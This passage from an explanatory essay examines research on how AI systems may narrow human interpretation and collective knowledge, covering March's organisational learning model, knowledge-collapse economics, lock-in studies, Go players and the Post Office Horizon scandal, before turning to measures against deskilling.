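Sometimes people converge because the system is right. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving from left to right, and after each estimate they saw an algorithm's estimate. When the algorithm was accurate, the average error of people's own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. People who saw estimates from an algorithm that overestimated began to overestimate too. The accurate algorithm improved people's estimates about as much as the other biased them, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

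The effective number doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of convergence. If it falls from 3.3 to 1.5 after the ten analysts read a summary, the summary may have misled them, or it may have been a good one that saved them an hour. To find out which, a researcher would have to give them some summaries that are right and some that are wrong. If variety fell only when the summary was right, the system would be working as intended. Vicente and Matute's experiments come close to this test, because the AI was right about most samples. But people made almost no errors on those samples with or without the AI, so in that task it could only do harm.

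### How much of this is about events?

Very little of this research involves working out what has happened. In the studies of stories and uses for a brick, people invent things, and variety is usually welcome for its own sake. The studies of tissue samples, faces and dots test perception, and people choose their answers within seconds from two options or a scale. The writing experiments concern opinions about society. Only the medical cases resemble the storm, because doctors had to explain mixed evidence from an open-ended set of possibilities (the coding system Zöller and colleagues used contains more than 83,000 disorders). Even there, an editorial board had checked that each case contained enough information to support the correct diagnosis. This is also the only study in which nobody saw the system's answer first, so it can't show whether seeing it would have narrowed the doctors' lists.

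Most participants also worked alone, and the researchers compared their answers afterwards. Officers in a control room talk to each other, which can make their interpretations less varied even without an AI system, as the crisis exercises in The Hague suggested. Because a real team may start with less variety, a system might remove less of it than these experiments suggest. It might also remove more, if the first officer to speak reads the heading aloud and this influences the others.

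## Can the narrowing feed on itself across a profession or a society?

Glickman and Sharot's network amplified people's bias and passed it on to its next users, and in a profession this could happen every year. If control rooms across a country write their incident reports with one system, and its developers train the next version on those reports, the new version will rarely suggest explanations that officers rarely record. Officers will then record those explanations even less often.

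A rare explanation can disappear by chance alone. If one report in a hundred gives a burst main as the cause, and the developers train the system on 100 reports picked at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions a burst main. If that happened and officers took every explanation from the system, no later report would mention one either. Real training sets are far larger, so they would lose only much rarer explanations this way. Officers also have other sources, such as residents who phone to report water coming up through the road.

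### March's shared code

The worry is older than AI. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploration (such as experimenting and searching for new ideas) from exploitation (refining and using what one already knows). Exploitation usually brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so organisations that learn from experience tend to do more of it and explore less. March argued that this works well in the short run but can destroy them in the long run.

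In his model, reality consists of 30 facts, each either true or false. Fifty people start with random beliefs, so for each fact a person may be right, be wrong or have no opinion. The organisation also has a code, its official set of beliefs, which starts out blank. In a control room, this might be a flood manual. Two things happen in each period:

1. People learn from the code. Where the manual takes a position that an officer doesn't share, she adopts it with probability p₁.
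2. The code learns from people. The editors pick out the officers who are right about more facts than the manual is, and may revise an entry to match the majority of that group. If k more of them reject the entry than accept it, the chance of a revision is 1 − (1 − p₂)^k.

The officers never check the facts themselves. Eventually they all agree with the manual about everything, including its mistakes, and nothing changes after that.

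The officers know more by then if they learned from the manual slowly. Suppose the manual is wrong about burst mains and ten officers know better. If p₁ is 0.9 and the editors do nothing for three periods, each of the ten has a 0.1% chance of still disagreeing with the manual, so almost certainly nobody is left who could correct the entry. If p₁ is 0.1, each has a 73% chance, and about seven still disagree. March got by far the best results when officers learned slowly and editors learned fast. When officers learned fast, results were better if editors learned more slowly.

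Learning fast makes sense for the individual officer, though, because the manual is usually more accurate than she is. March also tried a mix of fast and slow learners, which did better than a group in which everyone learned at the mix's average speed. The slow learners contributed most to the improvement, but the fast ones got most of the benefit, so individuals have little reason to choose to learn slowly.

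Agreement does the most damage when the world changes. In one set of simulations, each fact had a 2% chance of flipping in every period. With a fixed staff, the manual improved at first, then declined until it was no better than guesswork because no one was left who disagreed with it. When newcomers with random beliefs replaced one in ten staff each period, the manual stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced and helped only because their beliefs were different. Recruits who have trained on the same system since their first day might not help in this way.

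Unlike people in a control room, March's editors can tell which officers are right more often than the manual. Without that knowledge, the editors might follow the majority or whoever sounds most certain. Slow learning would then preserve the officers' false beliefs along with the true ones, and the editors couldn't tell which to adopt.

### When software makes the decisions

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) argue in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* that when a firm replaces human decisions with machine learning, its routines may become less diverse and its people may know less about causes and context. This could worsen what they call the myopia of learning, which Balasubramanian (2024) describes in *In the News and Trending* as focusing too much on the here and now.

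His example is a firm with 100 applications for one job. Software trained on past hiring decisions can pick the best five in seconds, but may pass over an excellent candidate who doesn't fit the pattern. In March's terms, using the software is like having a staff who all follow the code. Five recruiters with different hunches would occasionally hire someone unusual, and the firm would find out how she did, but it learns nothing about the people the software rejects.

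This is a theoretical argument, and Balasubramanian notes that the research didn't consider generative AI. Software also doesn't have to produce uniform results. A firm could set it to include one unusual candidate in every shortlist, and it would do so even when a tired recruiter might not.

A system that developers keep retraining on people's beliefs is closer to March's code, because the system and the people learn from each other. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model such a system in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. They find that some ways of weighting the training data reliably improve what people learn across a broad range of conditions, but only if the system updates below a certain speed. This resembles March's result that a slower code is better when people adopt it quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that replacing several local or specialised systems with a single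 global one makes people worse informed about at least one thing. For example, a mountain town that replaced its own system with a national one might become better informed about rivers but worse informed about landslides.

### Peterson's knowledge collapse

Peterson introduced the term "knowledge collapse" for a step-by-step shrinking of the range of information available to people. *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises the loop he proposed, in which language models tend to produce text near the centre of their training data. Their users mostly encounter this central material, and what they write under its influence goes into later training data, which narrows the range again.

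*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that a chatbot's answer is easier to get than a library book, which gives people an obvious incentive to take part in the narrowing. The harm falls on others. Someone who spends a week in an archive and publishes what she finds keeps it available to every later reader and model, but she alone gives up the week. Economists call such an effect on other people an externality, and people tend to do too little of anything whose benefits go mostly to others.

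The loop depends on two assumptions, that models tend to produce typical interpretations and that people accept them. A historian who builds her reputation on unusual finds has good reason to keep going to the archive. A user can also ask a model for ten unlikely explanations instead of one likely one, although people in a hurry may not.

The loop may form without retraining. Many systems search the web before they answer, and *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that their answers collapse when they retrieve documents they wrote. The paper suggests that human authors could have a similar effect. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then write and publish the article herself, and the system would later find its own list under her name. Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't flag the article. Journalists who all relied on Google's top results could cause the same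 problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

### An economic model of lost effort

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a different route, in which knowledge disappears because people stop making the effort that produces it. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed.

In the model, everyone has to get two things right in each period. One is a general fact that is the same for everybody, such as how a disease works, and the other is specific to the person's own situation, such as one patient's symptoms. People choose how much effort to put into learning. Through that effort they learn about their own situation and also produce a little general knowledge, which the community pools and passes on. The AI gives advice about each person's situation but adds nothing to general knowledge.

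The better the AI's advice is, the less people gain from their own effort, so they put in less of it. Each person ignores her contribution to general knowledge because it is too small to affect her own results. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare fault benefits when her own program runs again. Explaining the fault clearly on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, would help many others but bring her little. People therefore contribute too little even without AI, and the AI reduces their contribution further.

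General knowledge also goes out of date. If X is the precision of what the community knows, then

1/X(next) = 1/(X + cE) + Σ²,

where E is everyone's total effort, c is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes in a period. Suppose X is 1, cE is 1 and Σ² is 0.5. Then 1/X(next) is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and knowledge holds steady. If AI halves people's effort, X drops to 0.86. Because people need general knowledge to make use of what they learn about their own situation, their effort is now worth less to them, and they cut it again.

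Whether this spiral can end with no general knowledge left depends on how strongly people's effort responds to a lower reward. The critical value is an elasticity of 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%. When general knowledge is already scarce, halving it again cuts the reward for effort to about 71% of its previous level, and cuts the effort needed to maintain the knowledge to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people's effort only halves, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to an eighth, faster than the effort needed, so below some level knowledge declines to zero.

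If the elasticity is above 4 and the AI isn't too accurate, there are two stable outcomes, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model of a single learner. A community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps a high level of it, and one that starts with too little loses it all. A more accurate AI raises the starting level a community needs to avoid that loss. Past a certain accuracy, every community ends up with no general knowledge. If the elasticity is below 4, this trap is absent, but better AI still lowers general knowledge in the long run.

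In both cases, people are best off with an AI of limited accuracy, but the best accuracy may be close to the level at which knowledge collapses. For a very large community with an elasticity above 4, it is at least 80% of that level under the formula. Better sharing of what people learn always helps, because the same effort then produces more general knowledge.

### What the collapse depends on

Nobody knows whether the elasticity is above 4 in any profession. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% lower reward would reduce effort by about a third, which is a strong response. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the central result rests on a number the model's creators never measured. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar themselves say that professional standards, such as a minimum number of years in medical training, limit how far effort can fall.

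*Cognitive Commons* also describes the idea that AI can't create general knowledge as increasingly hard to believe. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar consider a version of their model in which AI produces some general knowledge. General knowledge then no longer falls to zero, but they report that the other results hold as long as AI isn't a perfect substitute for human effort.

A third assumption in the model, that accurate advice about someone's situation is worthless without general knowledge, probably matters as much. Yet a patient who gets the right drug may recover even if no doctor understands why it works. If advice had some value on its own, a collapse would harm people less. People would also always have some reason to learn about their own situation, which produces a little general knowledge, so general knowledge could never quite reach zero.

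*Your LLM needs a grandmother*, a response to the working paper, objects that all the people in the model are alike and that generations don't overlap. The model therefore has no older colleague who remembers how things used to work, and nobody who enjoys learning for its own sake. Such people could matter a good deal. In March's model of an organisation, slow learners helped preserve knowledge, and in Frigerio and colleagues' model, the trap shrank once they tracked individuals separately.

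Some evidence supports the first step, in which people contribute less. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found less activity on Stack Overflow as programmers turned to generative AI. Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. But fewer posts don't necessarily mean less knowledge, because many of the questions people stopped posting may already have been answered.

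### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for the whole feedback loop using a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations. They define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief.

In the mathematical model, people repeatedly measure a quantity, such as the height of a river, and each measurement contains random error. They tell an AI system what they believe, and it combines their beliefs and reports the result to all of them. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although her own belief is already part of it. She becomes more confident, the system includes her greater confidence in its next report, and everyone counts the same evidence again.

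The outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by two weights: λ₁, the weight the system gives each person's stated belief, and λ₂, the weight each person gives the system's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. If the product is above 1, confidence in the early evidence grows so fast that new measurements hardly count, and the group never arrives at the true value. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1. With six officers, both would have to exceed about 0.41. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give a large group's opinion less weight per member, so the product doesn't necessarily exceed 1 in a large population.

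The "false belief" is the group's final estimate, which is still an average of real measurements but gives too much weight to the early ones. It will almost certainly differ from the river's exact height, but perhaps by only a few centimetres. The effect disappears if people realise that the system is partly repeating what they told it and discount its reports enough.

Qiu and colleagues simulated a group by having 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, play people with opinions on four contested topics from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's views and sent the summary back. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group's opinions ended up close together near 0.1 or 0.9 in every case. But the simulated people and the authority were all the same model, which may have drifted towards positions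 it tends to produce anyway. The simulation shows a loss of variety, but because the simulated people received no new facts, it did not test whether the group could still revise its opinions. Qiu and colleagues recognise this and call for simulations that add new evidence.

The records, from a site that gave people access to ChatGPT, cover about 838,000 conversations with 167,062 users over 12 months. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, sorted them into a tree of related ideas, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They were mainly interested in moral, political and religious concepts.

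On the main measure, variety fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results were clearer when the site switched to a new version of a model. The trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches the study could examine. Among the most active 1% of users, each compared with their own earlier messages, all six measures of variety pointed downwards after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

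A sudden change when a new model version is introduced is harder to explain by gradual trends, such as a slow change in who uses the site. Still, Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human text. If it gave more uniform answers, or was better at a few popular tasks, people's messages might also become more alike. The drops are therefore consistent with the loop, but they don't show that people's influence on the model contributed to them. What people type into a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to what they believe, because they may not ask it about many of the subjects they have views on.

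### Narrower science, or more original science?

Scientists publish what they work on, which allows a larger test. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), accepted by *Nature*, Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who didn't. But collectively, work that used AI covered a narrower range of topics and led to less follow-on engagement between scientists.

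The career advantages may partly reflect who adopts AI, since ambitious scientists with large laboratories may both publish more and try new tools sooner. Hao and colleagues also find that AI-assisted work moves towards the areas with the most data. This can happen without anyone learning a narrower view of the world from AI, because scientists may simply choose topics where the tool works. The shift could still reinforce itself if research in those areas produced more data and attracted more AI-assisted research, much as patrols produced the records that attracted more patrols.

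Science can also narrow without AI. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) describes how papers that keep confirming an established theory can entrench it and stop rival theories from competing, though it stresses that claims of widespread stagnation remain highly speculative. A field that was already settling on one theory might also be the kind that has plenty of data for an AI tool.

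*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) seems to provide evidence against narrowing. Research that adopted AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and on short-term and long-term citations. The results varied considerably with how researchers used AI, and work that adapted it creatively to a field was especially likely to involve new objects of study. These are associations too, and the paper describes its measures of creativity as indirect.

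Both findings can be true. Ten laboratories might each combine a method and a protein that nobody had combined before, so every paper would count as novel, yet all ten would be working on proteins. Doshi and Hauser's study found the same pattern on a small scale: individual stories were better but more alike. For a profession that has to interpret events, collective range probably matters more than individual novelty, because the explanation it needs may lie in an area that everybody has left.

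### What Go players did

The best evidence against a general narrowing comes from the board game Go. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used a program stronger than any human to judge each move, comparing the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. Players made significantly better decisions after such programs appeared. They also made more previously unseen moves, which became associated with better play.

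The study covers a whole profession over seven decades, but it has no comparison group of players who never saw the programs. Players who imitated programs would also score well almost by definition, because a program judged the moves. And a new move shows that a player has left the old repertoire, but not that players now use a wider range of strategies. If all the professionals abandoned the same traditional opening for the same new one, novelty would rise for a while even if variety did not. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that people who learn from a powerful system inevitably get stuck in old interpretations. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition.

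Clear feedback may explain much of the difference. A Go player who copies a move without understanding it will soon face an opponent who exploits her lack of understanding, and the result will be clear when the game ends. She can then drop the move or study it further. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues that suggest why feedback matters. They studied Rogers' paradox, in which copying is easier than learning for oneself but leaves a population no better off in the long run, because the more people copy, the fewer keep up with a changing world. Adding an AI system that tracked the population's average belief didn't remove the paradox. The paradox disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after copying had failed, which they can do only if they notice the failure.

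Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because March argued that quick, clear results favour exploitation. A player who wins with a familiar opening has good reason to play it again. In Go, the exploration came from the programs. The strongest ones learn mainly by playing against themselves, so they can find moves that no human has tried, which players can then test in games. This also breaks the loop, because the programs don't need human play to keep improving. Qiu and colleagues list abilities that models acquire independently of people among the forces that could work against lock-in. A system that learns to interpret storms from officers' reports has no such independent source, because it can't replay the night to find out whether sending a crew up the hill would have been better.

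In a second model, March showed that unpredictable performance helps when many rivals compete for first place, because only an exceptionally good result wins, but hurts those trying to avoid last place. He expected information technology often to make results more reliable without making them much better on average, which would help an organisation avoid being the worst but might reduce its chance of being the best. Professional Go players compete to win and can risk losing a few games by trying a strange opening, whereas an emergency service whose public remembers mainly its worst night has a strong reason to interpret storms the way every other service does.

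## What happened when the Post Office trusted its computer's account of missing money?

For almost twenty years, the British Post Office blamed its branch operators for money that its computer system, Horizon, showed as missing. Many of the operators blamed Horizon. The case shows how an institution treated people who said a machine's output was wrong. It can't show what AI does to a group, because Horizon was accounting software that recorded transactions and added them up. It didn't rank evidence, write summaries or learn from its users.

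### Two explanations for a shortfall

Subpostmasters run branch post offices, often inside their own shops. The Post Office piloted its Horizon computer system in 1999 and installed it in branches in 2000. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have, and the subpostmaster counted what was there (*Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd*, Court of Appeal, 2021).

Suppose Horizon calculates that a branch should have £22,000 in cash, but the subpostmaster counts £20,000. Either £2,000 has gone missing or Horizon's figure is wrong. She can recount the cash and ring a helpline, but she can't check how Horizon arrived at its figure or dispute it in the system. At the end of the trading period, she has to declare her accounts complete before the branch can start the next one.

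The Post Office treated such a shortfall as a real loss caused by dishonesty or, at best, carelessness. Subpostmasters had to prove otherwise or pay, and understood that they could be dismissed if they did neither. Some used their savings or borrowed money. Others couldn't pay and entered false figures to make the accounts balance. The Post Office's demands thus led some people to commit a crime that then looked like proof of dishonesty, much as the managers McGregor described made their staff passive by controlling them tightly.

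The Post Office brought its own prosecutions. The 42 people whose appeals the court heard in 2021 had been convicted between 2003 and 2013. Courts across the United Kingdom wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to the first volume of the public inquiry's final report (summarised in Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 236 people went to prison. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, sees a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of what they had suffered.

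The High Court examined the software in *Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited* (Fraser, 2019). The judge found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had lasting effects on those accounts. He called the version in use until 2010 "not remotely robust".

### Could investigators look at the data?

Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, recorded every key that subpostmasters and their assistants pressed. The Post Office had a contractual right to see this record but could make only a limited number of requests each year. It relied instead on summary management data, which the judge found confusing, contradictory and sometimes wrong. In 2009, when the subpostmaster Seema Misra asked for Horizon data to defend herself, Post Office staff objected to the cost.

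The keystroke record might not have settled every case. Fujitsu could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without telling the subpostmaster, and those transactions would look like her own. An investigator would also have needed Fujitsu's bug reports to recognise a software fault. As far as the Court of Appeal knew, the prosecution hadn't disclosed any of those reports in the 42 cases.

The first link in the causal chain, filtered information, is therefore clearly present, though Horizon did only part of the filtering. The subpostmaster saw a total she couldn't break down. The investigators could have obtained better evidence but usually didn't.

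### Skills and roles

There is little sign of de-skilling. Some of the 42 had worked in post offices long before Horizon arrived, but they lacked access to the records. Nobody has shown that the investigators were ever able to diagnose software faults, so we can't say they lost that skill.

There is also little sign that people lost the ability to notice moral problems. In 2010, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed a bug then affecting about 40 branches. One proposed remedy was for Fujitsu to alter the branches' figures, and a note prepared for the discussion listed as a risk the "moral implications" of changing a branch's data without informing it. Yet the Post Office knew that particular bugs had affected certain branches but did not tell all of them.

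The investigators' role probably steered them towards looking for culprits. Their employer was the supposed victim of the theft, the creditor demanding repayment and the prosecutor. An official responsible for disclosing evidence in Misra's case classed an article about Horizon's reliability as sensitive because the defence could use it "to blame Horizon system for loss". A fair investigator would have treated such an article as a lead. The decision did not harm Misra, because the defence had supplied the article, but it shows how the official understood the job.

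But Horizon may not have created this role. The court judgments include no earlier period for comparison, so we can't tell from them whether identity construction played a part. The problem may also be older than Horizon. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that Capture, a program some branches used between 1992 and 2000, was probably faulty too, and that the government has set up a compensation scheme for its users.

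### Many doubters, kept apart

People never all explained the discrepancies the same way. Internal documents show that from November 2000 some Post Office staff believed Horizon was causing at least some of them. In 2001, several branches complained of "phantom sales", transactions that nobody had made. Royal Mail engineers who visited one branch saw them happen. Fujitsu still blamed the operators, a conclusion the judge called "simply and entirely unsupportable".

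The Post Office failed to revise its official explanation for the missing money, even though subpostmasters, engineers and some office staff all had reasons to suspect the software. Counting the different interpretations inside the organisation would have made it look healthier than it was, because the doubters had no influence on decisions about debts and prosecutions.

The doubters also had trouble finding one another. Many former subpostmasters have said that the Post Office told them nobody else had the problem. According to the Court of Appeal, neither Horizon nor the Post Office alerted branches to known bugs, which would have had much the same effect. A subpostmaster with one strange shortfall can't easily tell a software fault from her own mistake, but if forty had compared their accounts, they might have seen the same error in all of them. The Post Office and Fujitsu could have made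 that comparison, but each subpostmaster had only her own branch's accounts.

### Did each conviction make a fault costlier to admit?

In August 2010, Rod Ismay, the Post Office's head of product and branch accounting, wrote a report defending Horizon. He cited successful prosecutions as evidence that the subpostmasters were guilty and the system was sound, but many of those prosecutions had relied on Horizon's figures. He was counting the same evidence twice, as people do in Qiu and colleagues' model when they treat an AI system's report as independent of what they told it.

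Ismay also considered an independent review, but warned that if people thought the Post Office doubted its own system, it would have to halt every prosecution, and the Court of Appeal might question past convictions and imprisonments. Because one admission would affect all the cases, each new conviction made that admission more damaging. This is an inference from Ismay's reasoning, as nobody measured this effect year by year, but it fits what happened. In 2001, the Post Office could have investigated phantom sales at a few branches. By the end of September 2026, according to Lloyd, more than £1.7 billion in compensation had gone to 14,000 people, many more than were ever convicted.

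The case therefore passes one of the three tests of path dependence, because the Post Office's belief became hard to reverse. The other two tests are harder to apply. We can't tell whether early accidents decided what the Post Office believed, because we can't compare it with another Post Office that investigated the first complaints properly. It seems to have blamed operators from the start, so the convictions probably entrenched a view it already favoured. We also can't tell whether the belief outlasted its cause, because the bugs kept producing shortfalls for most of the period.

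### Honest error or concealment?

People whose interpretation has narrowed either don't see the alternative or sincerely reject it, whereas people who conceal something know about it. Telling the two apart requires finding out what particular people knew when they acted, because an accounts clerk in 2003 may have believed in Horizon while a manager in 2010 did not.

The 2010 note is strong evidence of concealment. The people who wrote it knew that software was causing the discrepancies at those 40 branches, and they listed among the possible effects that the bug could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". The judge concluded that the two organisations kept the information to themselves so that the Post Office could keep asserting that Horizon's data were sound. In August 2013, Simon Clarke, a barrister at a firm advising the Post Office on prosecutions, wrote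 that he had heard of an instruction to destroy the minutes of a call about Horizon's defects. His account was second-hand, but if the Post Office had merely trusted its computer, it would have had no reason to destroy the minutes.

Other evidence better fits the view that the Post Office sincerely believed its computer. Ismay wrote that a review would give outsiders "the same confidence that we have". At the trial in 2019, Latif, a subpostmaster whom the Post Office had trusted to train others, described moving £2,000 between two terminals and seeing it vanish from the system. The Post Office insisted this couldn't have happened. The judge called this "institutional obstinacy", but the Post Office was also defending an expensive lawsuit, which gave it a reason to deny everything.

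Some people may have avoided finding out whether Horizon was at fault, rather than concealing faults they knew about. In 2013, after a subpostmaster reported a phantom cheque, a senior official answered that there was already "enough on with people asking us to look at things". The judge thought this showed a lack of interest "bordering on fearfulness" of what an investigation might find. Williams concluded that senior and less senior employees knew, or "at the very least should have known", that the earlier version of Horizon could make errors, which allows for either explanation. He has not yet published the remaining volumes of his report, so any judgement about individuals is provisional. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry says the volumes will appear together after the people he criticises have had a chance to respond.

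Money also mattered. The Post Office collected the shortfalls as debts, and some 580 High Court claimants put their losses at about £18 million, or roughly £31,000 each. Checking the audit data would have cost money and might have cancelled a debt. Someone who sincerely trusted Horizon could also have thought the check a waste, so the decision to save money doesn't show what anyone believed. The objection to Misra's request is more telling, because she was facing prosecution and the law required the Post Office to disclose evidence that might help her, whatever its staff believed about Horizon.

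The courts made convictions easier by presuming that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Middle Temple's *Abuse at the Post Office*, a lawyers' commentary on the appeals, concludes that nobody should assume computer records are always accurate. The presumption helps to explain how doubtful figures led to convictions, but not why the Post Office trusted the figures. Removing it would not have protected everyone, because a court might well still have believed Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu employee who stated in various cases that Horizon recorded and accounted for data accurately. Clarke found that Jenkins had known of at least two bugs and had not mentioned them.

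Unequal power best explains the subpostmasters' behaviour. The Post Office told them they had to cover every loss, which overstated what their contracts required, and the judge called its letters to one of them "oppressive". Some paid for losses they never accepted as theirs. This wasn't automation bias, because they hadn't come to believe the computer. Anyone who took their repayments as agreement would have wrongly concluded that they had come to share the Post Office's interpretation of the losses.

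Some staff, especially in the early years, may therefore have honestly overlooked other explanations for the missing money. But others knew about the bugs and kept quiet, and reminding them to consider those explanations would have been useless.

### Who reopened the question?

The pressure came almost entirely from outside. Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, began campaigning in about 2003, and the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance formed in November 2009, according to *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), a post on the journalist's blog Post Office Scandal. The alliance let isolated people learn that others had the same problem. Also in 2009, a computing magazine reported on Horizon's faults and two members of parliament passed on their constituents' complaints.

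In 2012 the Post Office appointed an outside firm, Second Sight, which concluded that Horizon could in some circumstances be systemically flawed from a user's point of view. Clarke came closest to reopening the question from within, though he too worked for an outside firm. In July 2013 he advised the Post Office that it had breached its duty to defendants by not disclosing the bugs, and a review of past prosecutions began. But his advice did not reach the appellants until November 2020. The Post Office stopped bringing its own prosecutions in about 2015 but continued to defend Horizon in court.

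Convicted subpostmasters began applying in 2015 to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts. Hundreds of subpostmasters also sued in the High Court. The Post Office settled at the end of 2019 for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees, according to City AM. The judge ruled on the software within days, and the commission relied on those findings when it referred the convictions. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions and rejected the other three appeals, according to its later judgment (Court of Appeal, 2021). A television drama brought the case to a much wider public in January 2024, after the courts had found Horizon unreliable.

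The outsiders succeeded partly because a court could make the Post Office produce documents. Fujitsu's bug reports came out in the High Court case, and the judge had no evidence that any earlier court had seen them. The Post Office had been entitled to read them all along under its contract with Fujitsu.

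## Which measures keep people able to interpret for themselves and to disagree?

Many subpostmasters suspected that Horizon's figures were wrong but couldn't make the Post Office reconsider. The Post Office needed a procedure that forced it to reopen the question. Officers who have read only summaries for years may be unable to come up with another explanation, even though their colleagues would listen to one. Such officers need practice interpreting events themselves. A group with both the skill and the procedure might still go wrong because everyone in it started with the same idea. Most of the experiments so far concern practice.

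### Deciding before the system answers

One way to keep people practising is to hide the system's answer until they have given their own. Each officer in the control room would read twenty raw messages and write down a cause before the heading appeared. Betting on RadPlan's output, as the physicist's team did, serves the same purpose and is more enjoyable.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested measures of this kind, which they called "cognitive forcing". *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendations relied less on wrong ones than people who saw them with an explanation immediately. The people who had to decide first liked the experience less.

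The 2025 experiment was less encouraging. In it, 628 people chose the best exercise for fictional clients, most of them with help from an AI that was wrong about four of the 14 clients. When the AI was wrong, people who decided before seeing its suggestion ended up with its answer 59% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw the suggestion from the start with the same type of explanation. Deciding first also made people feel less competent and less free to choose. The 2021 study used different tasks and explanations, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but deciding first doesn't look like a reliable protection.

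Answering before seeing a system's answer does not stop people from absorbing its bias over time. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, participants always answered before they saw the network's answer, and their first answers still drifted towards it. An officer who writes down a cause at midnight, before she sees the system's heading, has practised interpreting and left a record of her view, but the heading can still influence how she reads the messages at one o'clock.

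A system can also make people pause or give a reason. A pause takes the same time whether or not the officer uses it to think. Requiring reasons discourages disagreement if the officer can accept the heading with one click but must type a paragraph to override it. Asking for a sentence either way would take longer, but disagreeing would no longer require more work than agreeing.

Researchers have tried another kind of friction on doctors who read spine X-rays. The AI's advice appears next to similar earlier X-rays, and if the AI classified one of those wrongly, the doctor has a reason to look again. Comparing her diagnoses before and after the advice can show whether she relies on the tool sensibly, but not whether she will still read X-rays well without it a year later.

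### Feedback on how people use the system

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to change what people asked an AI for while leaving them free to ask for anything. In August 2026, 704 adults in Britain practised ten fraction problems, saw the correct solution after each, and then solved six more without help. The AI explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only to people who explicitly asked for it.

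After each practice problem, some participants read a short AI-written note that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. The note did not tell them to ask for less help. Psychologists call this kind of note metacognitive feedback because it concerns how people monitor their own thinking.

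Other participants earned ten points for a correct answer if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no monetary value.

| Group | Complete answers requested in practice | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
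| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

With the points and no-points groups combined, people who got feedback requested complete answers on about 12% of the practice problems, compared with 16% for those who didn't. The people who got feedback also solved more of the test problems (66%, compared with 60%). The points had no significant effect on either outcome. Both effects of feedback were significant in the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had planned in advance (p = 0.026 and 0.030), but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in two-sided tests.

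The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a habit. With or without it, nearly 40% of people asked for at least one complete answer. Those who did asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. The points, by contrast, made people use the assistant less for everything, including help that might have taught them something.

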